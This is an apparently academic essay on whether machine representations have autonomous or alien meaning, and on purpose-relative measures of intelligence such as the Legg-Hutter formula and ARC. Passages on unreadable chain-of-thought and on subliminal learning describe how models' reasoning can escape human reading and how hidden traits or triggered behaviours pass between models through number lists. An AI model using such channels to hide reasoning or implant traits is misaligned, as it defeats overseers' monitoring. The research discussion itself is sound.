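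The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the last improvement amounts to one puzzle. There was also no comparison group. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may have improved because they learned the kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays, or because the second set of puzzles was easier.

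In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, let Black drive it away with a pawn, and retreated it to a square it could have reached in one move. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight there. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, and in one continuation White can then profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster saw the point after reading the calculation. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness in this way is an old idea. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies such ideas and how it combines them, since it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity.

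AlphaZero is a good example of autonomous meaning if teleosemantics is right, because training kept its internal states for helping it win games, and nobody had to interpret them. It doesn't illustrate alien content well, since the players who studied its concepts could describe what they had learned in ordinary chess vocabulary. The method used to find these concepts kept only what a weaker player could learn from examples, so it would probably have missed anything much stranger. Most of what it discarded was presumably noise or useful in only a single position, but it might also have discarded a concept beyond human reach.

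### Dogs labelled as frogs

By changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, researchers can make a network classify a dog as a frog. Many of them regarded such errors as malfunctions. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks were responding to real patterns that people don't use, and they tested this with a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

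1. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network put it in the next category on the list. Dogs became frogs for the network, and frogs became horses, though people saw no difference.
2. They relabelled the photographs to match, so that every picture of a dog now had the label "frog".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
4. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

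A person who learned from this collection would call every dog a frog. But the new network classified 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would have given 10%, and normal training about 95%. The network can only have learned to do this from the tiny alterations, which must therefore resemble something in real pictures of frogs. When the researchers chose the new category at random, accuracy was 63%.

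Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that some alterations fool one network but that another learns nothing from them, so some of these errors are malfunctions. In 2020 Cameron Buckner asked whether the patterns behind the other errors belong to the things in the photographs or are artefacts of how a network processes images. A lens flare is a similar artefact, a bright disc that appears in the photograph but was not in the scene. Artefacts can still be informative. A passing siren keeps the same note, but we hear the pitch change and can tell from this how the siren is moving.

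People may also perceive the patterns to some extent. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants picked the copy altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, even though neither copy looked like a cat.

These patterns come closer than AlphaZero's concepts to being both autonomous and alien. People supplied the labels, but nobody chose the patterns, and the network can use them without anyone interpreting them. They are alien only in the weak sense, like the data-mining program's factor, because someone could write each one as a formula over pixels. If Buckner's suspicion is right, the network's states may represent something about photographs rather than anything about frogs.

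### New words for a model's concepts

One response to unfamiliar concepts is to name them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines sort things differently and need new words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. This proposal is close to the integration that Cappelen and Dever describe with "gloobish".

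A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To coin a word, researchers add one new list and adjust it until the model responds as they want to prompts that contain the word. They leave the model's other weights unchanged, so the word can only use abilities the model already has. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to make one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes a model's answers more varied.

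Both words express concepts that people already had, so the experiments show people teaching a machine a human concept. In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim took a small step toward machines teaching people by asking models to explain their new words. The explanations were usually sensible, but some models offered synonyms that seem unrelated to the concept and yet had the same effect when used in a prompt. "Lack", for example, made answers shorter.

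An English word here does something for a model that it doesn't do for people, which is what Cappelen and Dever warned about. However, "lack" is close to "lacking in detail", and the model may have learned that association from human writers. The word's effect is also easy to describe in English. So far, neologisms have given no example of alien content, and the new words have autonomous meaning only if the model's internal states already had it.

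### How a signal gets its meaning

Two machines can develop a signal that nobody taught them. In 1969 David Lewis described a game in which a sender can see the state of the world and a receiver can act on it. In one example, a light is red or green with equal chances. The sender can send signal A or signal B, neither of which means anything at the start, and the receiver can open or close a switch. Both win if the receiver opens the switch on red and closes it on green.

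Brian Skyrms and others have studied players who learn by a simple rule. The sender keeps an urn for each colour of light, with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver keeps an urn for each signal, with one ball marked "open" and one marked "close". Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, follows its label and puts the ball back. If they win, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to that urn.

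At first, they win half the time. Suppose that in the first round the light is red, the sender draws A, the receiver draws "open", and they win. The red urn now holds two As and one B, and the urn for signal A holds two "opens" and one "close". The next time the light is red, their chance of winning is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%.

Their chance of winning on green has dropped to 5/12, because a receiver who gets signal A will probably open the switch. But if they win on green, the chance that they used B is now 3/5. A win with B would make B more likely for green and increase the difference in how the two signals are used. Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that, in this game, such players are certain to approach perfect signalling in the long run. Whether A is eventually paired with red or green depends on early luck.

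After enough rounds, signal A meets the three conditions that teleosemantics sets for representation: it carries information about the light, reinforcement has kept it because it carries that information, and the receiver uses it to respond to the light. Whether A means "the light is red" or "open the switch" remains unclear, since both fit equally well. If balls in urns can have any meaning at all, this is a case of autonomous meaning, though its content is already familiar to people.

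Networks that play such games with pictures can develop odder signals. In 2016 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had one network send a symbol to tell another which of two photographs to pick, and the pair learned to succeed almost every time. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found in 2018 that networks trained on photographs could also play the game with patches of random noise, so their symbols apparently tracked surface properties of the images rather than what the photographs showed. A shortcut through the task explains these symbols well enough, though they may, like the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, have contents that people have no words for.

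### Coordination without a common code

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that partners who coordinate perfectly mean the same things by their signals. They used a version of Lewis's game in which the sender and receiver are in separate rooms. The sender sees the light but not the receiver's action, and the receiver can't see the light. Both learn whether they won, but neither knows which action suits which colour, and they swap roles from round to round.

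Two agents who play this game can settle into the following pattern, which wins every time:

| Sender | Receiver | Light | Signal | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Red | A | Open |
| X | Y | Green | B | Close |
| Y | X | Red | B | Open |
| Y | X | Green | A | Close |

When X sends A, the light is red, but when Y sends A, it is green. If X received its own signal for red, it would close the switch and lose.

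Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents won virtually every time, yet in about half of the rounds the sender would have acted differently from the receiver if it had received its own signal. When a third agent then joined, the group often failed to recover. After another 10,000 rounds, its average score was 0.80, where 1 means always winning and −1 means always losing.

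With three agents from the start, such misunderstandings fell to about 2% of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without trouble. This is because each agent's signals have to work on both of the others, so those two must respond to them alike. Since this is true of every pair, all three respond in the same way, and so must send in the same way. When the researchers kept two of the three agents from playing with each other, the misunderstandings returned.

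"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word for what the pairs did. Each agent stores what it sends separately from how it responds, and nothing in the program connects the two. The pair in the table has two one-way codes that happen to use the same letters, and each code works perfectly. Similarly, a couple could use "the usual" for years without confusion if it meant tea when she said it and coffee when he did.

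The result is still evidence against judging meaning only by whether dealings succeed. Kripke's grocer concludes that his customer means the same thing he does because their transactions go well, and X and Y could each conclude the same about the other. The codes have about as much autonomous meaning as those in Lewis's game, and nothing about their content is alien.

### Books, hats and balls

The most famous code produced by machines appeared in a study of bargaining. In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook described programs that negotiated over how to divide a few books, hats and balls, which the two sides valued differently. The programs first learned from 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved by reinforcement learning against a copy of themselves. When both copies kept learning, their wording drifted away from English, so the researchers kept one copy fixed.

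A few weeks later, newspapers published an exchange in which one program wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last words. The researchers had changed the experiment's settings because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people, but many newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an artificial intelligence because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, publicly called the coverage irresponsible and said that changing an experiment's parameters was not the same as shutting down an AI.

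The programs earned points for good deals and none for good English, so it is unsurprising that their English deteriorated. The repetitions may have encoded quantities, with "hat" said three times to request three hats, or they may have been a meaningless by-product of training. To find out, the researchers would have had to change the number of repetitions and see whether the other program's offers changed. Any code would have been about books, hats and balls, so the exchange is no evidence of alien content and uncertain evidence of autonomous meaning. The programs behaved more interestingly in plain English, sometimes asking for an item that was worth nothing to them and later giving it up as though it were a concession.

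### Agreeing on a letter

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether language models could form a convention as a group. They took at least 24 copies of a model and paired them at random in each round. Both members of a pair chose a letter from a short list and gained points if they chose the same one. The researchers showed each copy only its own last few rounds and didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

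The groups nevertheless soon settled on a single letter. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual copies with no history showed no preference between them. A small number of copies that always gave a different letter could overturn an established convention, though the number needed varied greatly between models.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game, since such experiments are well known and the instructions resemble descriptions of them. Copies of one model also have the same biases, so they agree more easily. Both points make the convention less impressive as a machine invention, though neither shows that it didn't form.

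The bigger limitation is that the winning letter doesn't name anything. It is a convention like driving on the left, which isn't about anything either. So this experiment is an example of a norm among machines, but the norm has no content, either autonomous or alien. It would come closer to a language if the models used the letter to pick out one thing among several, as the players in Lewis's game use their signals.

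### When written reasoning stops looking like English

A language model's chain of thought usually reads like a person thinking aloud, because the model learned to write from human text. Reinforcement learning can change this if it rewards only the final answer, because nothing in the training then keeps the wording of the intermediate steps close to ordinary usage.

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that its model R1-Zero mixed languages in its chains of thought, which were often hard to read. DeepSeek had trained the model to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of written reasoning. For the next version, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions"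 unusually often in its reasoning, in ways that readers found hard to interpret.

Arun Jose compared the written reasoning of 14 models in 2025. Many of those trained with reinforcement learning wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave readable answers. Accuracy fell by 53% when he made models answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, so the unreadable parts seemed to help. But when he had a model attempt the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right.

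Some of this unreadable text is probably shorthand. Someone who speaks two languages may take notes in both, and her notes can baffle other people even if they could have had every thought in them. Some of it may be left over from training, which reinforces the useless words in a chain of thought along with the useful ones when the chain leads to a right answer. Unreadable text could also help a model without meaning anything. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve certain problems better by writing a row of dots before answering, since each dot gave the model more time to compute.

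Training might give a word a new function, and this is the possibility that bears on meaning. If a model learned to write "overshadow" whenever it dropped one line of argument for another, and its later steps relied on this, the word would have a function in the model that it didn't inherit from English. That would be autonomous meaning with familiar content, since "drop this line" is easy to say in English. The published examples don't show whether this has happened, and none of them requires alien content. The examples still matter to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

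### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason without putting its steps into words. Normally, it turns its internal state into a word at each step and reads that word as its next input. In Coconut, a method Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model uses the internal state itself as the next input.

In tests, the small language model GPT-2 reasoned either with vectors or in writing. On puzzles that required following a network of links between made-up categories, such as "every terpus is a brimpus", it was right 97% of the time with vectors and 77.5% of the time with written reasoning. On school arithmetic problems it did worse with vectors, at 34% against 43% with written reasoning.

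Hao and colleagues also looked at what the vectors contained. In one problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. When they converted the first vector into words, the most likely words included "180" and "9", the first results on two different routes to the answer (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). In the category puzzles, the vectors similarly gave weight to several links at once, whereas a written step can follow only one.

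Researchers have since extended the approach to planning, images, memory and messages between models. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey this work and call such vectors "machine-native", in contrast to human-readable text. They argue that much of the text in written reasoning is there for grammar and flow, and that reducing a rich internal state to one word at each step loses information.

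Every language model computes with vectors between one word and the next, and these methods let it do so for longer. "Machine-native" describes the format, which people can't read, but they may still be able to express its contents. In Hao and colleagues' examples, the contents were numbers and links between categories. A state that keeps several possibilities open, each with its own weight, is a bit more like Cappelen and Dever's maps than like a sentence, but English can express it with "probably this, or else that". On a teleosemantic view, the vectors are good candidates for autonomous meaning, because training shaped them for use inside the model and nobody reads them, but they haven't yet provided a clear example of alien content.

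### Numbers that pass on a love of owls

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for Qwen2.5-7B, a freely available model, with some differences in the size of the effect.

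It can look as though the first model, the teacher, hid a message in the numbers for the student. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to doubt this. Suppose that the teacher acquired its love of owls through a small change to its weights, Δ_T. The same change also slightly alters the numbers it produces, by about JΔ_T, where J records how each weight affects the output. A student that starts with the same weights and takes a small step towards matching those numbers changes its own weights by

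Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so by copying the numbers the student also moves towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it. A student with different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. This simplest version of the argument assumes small changes and a squared measure of error. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its preference from an instruction, because the instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights.

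Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, examined whether the numbers have any conceptual link with the animal. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If links like this carried the preference, adding random noise to the weights of both models should weaken the effect by blurring what they had learned. Instead, the noise made the effect 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. They conclude that accidental quirks shared by teacher and student carry much of the preference. On this view, a teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers needn't produce similar lists of numbers.

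At first, the effect seemed to need two models with the same origin, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that preferences can also pass through number lists between unrelated models, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same small model, the student favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did in 97% of training runs, and the typical gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Some preference also passed between models of different designs.

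Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in how often each number came first in a list. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. So in the first family, much of the preference came from how common each number was and didn't require a hidden pattern in their order.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Many of them train the student with LoRA, a method that adds a small correction to the model's weights instead of changing them all freely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared only for some sizes of correction and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained by a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same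 standard introduction as in training, but in only 13% without it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reject the title's claim in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the speed of learning separately for each size of correction, the smallest corrections passed on the preference best. Trained on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest correction named the cat 87% of the time, while one whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. Other ways of restraining the student also strengthened the effect, which suggests that LoRA matters because it restrains learning. Using more lists strengthened the effect too. Tang and colleagues got the effect in a small model without LoRA. So the effect is real, though Nief and colleagues have good evidence that it can depend heavily on the prompt.

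The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27% to 60%, while a student trained on an untrained model's answers didn't improve. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher had generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. In both experiments, teacher and student came from the same model.

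The lists carry information about the teacher, and training on them affects the student, but that doesn't make them a language. In these experiments, nothing selected the numbers because they carried that information, and neither model uses them in dealing with owls. By the standards of teleosemantics, the lists therefore don't represent owls, so they have neither autonomous meaning nor alien content. If two people agreed to use such lists to pass preferences from one model to another, the lists would acquire a derived meaning, like that of a road sign.

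## Measuring intelligence when purposes may not be shared

Nobody had to understand AlphaZero's concepts to see that they worked, because AlphaZero won its games. Most of what people call intelligent behaviour has no final score, so somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) mention from research on animals that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Hardly anyone accepts that, presumably because survival and reproduction aren't the kind of success we have in mind when we call something intelligent.

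This suggests an argument that people always measure intelligence by someone's purposes:

1. To call something intelligent is to say that it does well at something.
2. What counts as doing well depends on a purpose.
3. So anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a purpose to measure it by.

If the argument is sound, two people with different purposes could rank the same machines differently without either making a mistake. The argument supports only the claim about measurement. It would fail if someone found a measure that favoured no purpose over any other.

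### Intelligence and the observer

In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

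Turing then described an experiment that Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, identifies as the first version of the Turing test. A poor chess player plays an opponent in another room, who is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that an operator carries out by hand. Turing had tried something like this himself and reported that the player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he has.

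The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists three views philosophers hold about the test: that thinking is nothing more than behaving like a thinker, that success in the test is evidence about what goes on inside the machine, and that a machine thinks if we respond to it as a thinker. Proudfoot defends the last view. In *Turing’s Three Senses of ‘Emotional’*, she compares intelligence with colour and beauty. On this kind of theory, something is red only if it looks red, so a physicist's description of the light that left out the people looking at it would not explain what redness is.

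A theory like this has to specify suitable observers and conditions, because looking red to someone with a fever doesn't count. Proudfoot finds both in Turing's later game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she states the criterion that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no limits on the topic. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine is logically possible, but nobody could build it.

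Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning us against letting our feelings affect our judgement. Proudfoot replies that in Turing's game, the machine does well precisely when the interrogator imagines it is intelligent. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that such a test would reward engineers for building deceptive machines. Proudfoot sees no reason to expect a machine built only to deceive, for example with canned remarks, to do better in the game than other machines. In early contests modelled on the game, interrogators were so afraid of being fooled that they preferred to risk mistaking a person for a machine. Proudfoot also rejects Shlomo Danziger's suggestion that machines would be intelligent once society saw them that way. Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll.

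Proudfoot makes a good case that Turing held this view, but the view itself is harder to believe. Suppose a brain scientist learned to predict everything her neighbour says. She might find him less impressive, but he wouldn't have become less intelligent. Proudfoot can reply that the criterion calls for an average interrogator, not an expert. But we discount the colour judgements of people with a fever because they see colours badly, whereas the scientist knows more about her neighbour than anyone else does, so it isn't clear why her response shouldn't count. Turing's remark is more convincing as a description of how people judge intelligence than as an account of what intelligence is.

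Even if Proudfoot is right about intelligence, her criterion doesn't rule out intelligence in a machine very unlike us. Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test, so passing is enough for intelligence but isn't required. The comparison with colour also allows for observers other than humans. Just as bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that look plain to people, one machine might recognise intelligence in another whose behaviour looks to us like noise.

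### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and robots. They worried that people who design tests for animals favour human senses and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a test that relied on sight would underrate them.

After comparing dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal training. The environment sends the agent a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent has to find out what produces it. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins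 if the guess is right. "One" is the best guess for fair coins, but an intelligent player would change her guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

Their measure adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
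- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
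- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so the tests already reward a preference for simplicity.

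The measure gives some sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that remembers which actions were rewarded scores higher, since it gets at least some reward almost everywhere.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the weights favour simple environments too strongly. An agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

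The measure only partly answers the argument about purposes. E includes environments that reward winning at chess, finding food, losing at chess or avoiding food, along with environments for every other purpose that a computer could score. But the measure gives some purposes more weight than others, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

### How the ranking can reverse

Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of anything by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. For this reason, Legg and Hutter considered the choice of machine fairly unimportant. But while 20 extra bits would hardly affect the measured complexity of a novel, adding them to an environment's description divides its weight by about a million.

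A small example shows what can happen. Suppose there are only two environments, a number game and a scent trail, and two agents. Ada is good with numbers and earns 0.9 in the number game but 0.3 on the scent trail. Rex has a good nose and earns 0.4 in the number game and 0.8 on the trail. On machine U, the shortest program for the number game is 2 bits long and the shortest program for the trail is 4 bits long. On machine U′, the lengths are the other way round. Ada's score on U is then

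(1/4 × 0.9) + (1/16 × 0.3) = 0.244,

and the other scores follow in the same way:

| Reference machine | Weight of number game | Weight of scent trail | Ada's score | Rex's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.244 | 0.150 |
| U′ | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.225 |

Ada ranks as more intelligent than Rex under U but less intelligent under U′, although neither of them has changed. Arithmetic is easy to program on U, while U′ might have been designed mainly for tasks involving smell.

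Such differences need not average out, even though real programs are much longer than four bits and the full measure includes infinitely many environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. (Hutter also helped to invent the measure.) They describe an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it gets the full reward for ever, or to hell, where it gets nothing. They then construct a measure of the same general kind that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all others a total of 0.001. Any agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is.

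Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. With a suitably chosen machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score nearly 1. An agent that always does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

A defender of the measure can say that nobody would choose such a machine and that a natural one would give sensible rankings, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that Legg and Hutter once suggested picking the machine with the fewest internal states. But engineers can reduce the number of states by letting the machine use more symbols, so somebody still has to choose how many symbols to allow. Leike and Hutter consider requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on some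 standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. They also report that Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but failed because the average he needed doesn't exist.

If Ada did at least as well as Rex in every environment and better in some, Rex could not rank ahead under any choice of machine or weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ever beats another in this way when every computable environment counts, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its action and punishes the other.

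That doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. One agent could beat another in every environment that resembles life on Earth, or in every board game that people play, and most of us would call it more intelligent. But we would have chosen those environments because they matter to us or because we expect to encounter them. Legg and Hutter's formula leaves the choice of purpose to whoever picks the reference machine, so it doesn't refute the argument it seemed to answer.

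The formula also assumes that the agent tries to get the reward. Legg and Hutter admit that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective, but they say its intelligence would be impossible to observe and of no practical consequence. An agent that has its own objective and ignores the reward is a bigger problem for the formula, because it could be extremely capable and still score close to zero. Its intelligence might also have large practical consequences.

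### Stating the human assumptions

François Chollet instead argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that every test favours some kinds of system, and that its designers should state its assumptions. He thought tests meant to compare machines with people should assume only what people already bring to any new problem.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people play chess equally well, and one has played a hundred games while the other has played a hundred thousand. They have the same skill, but the first has learned far more from each game. Stripped of its averages and weightings, his formula has the form

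intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience).

The difficulty of generalising is how far new situations differ from those the system has encountered. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives afterwards. A program whose developers wrote a complete chess strategy into it gets little credit for playing well, because its priors already include the strategy.

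To compare machines with people fairly, Chollet relied on research into what human infants seem to know very early: that objects persist and move as wholes, that some objects pursue goals, and that things can be counted and have shapes and positions. He designed the coloured-square puzzles in his test, ARC, to require no other knowledge. Someone who has never been to school should be able to see that a shape in one grid has moved or doubled in the next.

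This is more honest than claiming that a test is neutral, and it makes the results easier to interpret. If a machine that perceives the world by echoes does badly on ARC, we know that it may lack our habit of seeing patches of colour as objects. Chollet's approach still depends on the choice of reference machine, because his full definition also measures difficulty and priors by the lengths of programs. It can compare two machines that both lack human priors only by how well they handle problems made for people.

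Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that a mind with different strengths from ours and a different way of working could still be generally intelligent, and that current language models already are. They think people hold machines to standards that no human could meet, such as never making a strange mistake. However, they judge generality largely by the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A machine can therefore pass while working in an unhuman way, but it gets no credit for being good at tasks outside that range. Most people who say that intelligence needn't resemble ours judge it in the same way.

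Disagreement about which abilities matter also explains some disputes over particular machines. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares several verdicts on language models. Researchers impressed by the range of things GPT-4 could do in 2023 considered it an early form of general intelligence, while Yann LeCun, who cared more about planning and understanding the physical world, ranked such systems below a house cat. Nguyen suggests that people would argue less if English had a separate word for each of these abilities. That would remove some disputes, but people would still disagree about which abilities matter.

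### Unfair tests and unfamiliar methods

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have identified two errors people make when they test language models by human standards. Both lead people to deny an ability that the model has.

In one of the errors, which Millière and Rathkopf call *auxiliary oversight*, a tester overlooks a factor that is unrelated to the ability being tested but keeps the model from showing it. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen re-examined a comparison in which people had done better than language models at processing sentences nested inside other sentences. The people had been given instructions and practice, while the models had been given only the sentences. When Lampinen gave a model a few examples first, it did better than the people.

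In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing said that he didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In his imitation game, he hid the players and had them communicate in writing so that their looks and speed wouldn't matter. But the game still favours anyone who converses like a person, and that advantage is larger than the one good looks would give.

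Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a test that requires fewer unrelated skills. A model that has learned English grammar might still be bad at answering questions about whether a sentence is correct. Millière and Buckner describe a better method, which is to give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would assign a higher probability to "is". Modern models usually assign the higher probability to the correct verb, even when many words separate it from its subject.

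The other error is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means dismissing a method because people don't use it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did a kind of addition in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit, as the hours do on a clock. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining rotations. Children don't learn to add that way, but the method is mathematically sound and gave the right answers for sums the network had not seen in training, so it would be odd to deny that the network could add.

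A critic might worry that these two ideas can excuse anything. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can blame the test, and whenever it succeeds by a suspicious method, they can call the suspicion chauvinism. Defenders can answer this by saying in advance what would count against each excuse. If a format is hiding an ability, changing the format should reveal it. If an unfamiliar method is a good one, it should keep working when the problems change. Nguyen mentions models that solved research-level mathematics problems but claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This mistake would count heavily against a human mathematician, because people learn decimals long before advanced mathematics. Models may learn in a different order, so it is less clear what the mistake reveals about them.

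### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces Chollet's puzzles with small video games. Without being told the rules or the aim, the player has to find out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with humans. People can solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% at release.

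On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, each obtained with a different *harness*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task by showing it the state of the game, storing its notes and passing on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

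Either score could be misleading. If the standard harness makes the model lose track of what it has already tried, the missing 37 points may be due to poor note-keeping, and treating them as a failure to reason would be auxiliary oversight. But if OpenAI's features organise the model's experience exactly as these games require, some of the intelligence belongs to the engineers. The same question arises when students bring notes to an exam, and the answer depends on what the exam is for. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models. A company that wanted to know what Astra could do with the best available software would care more about the other figure.

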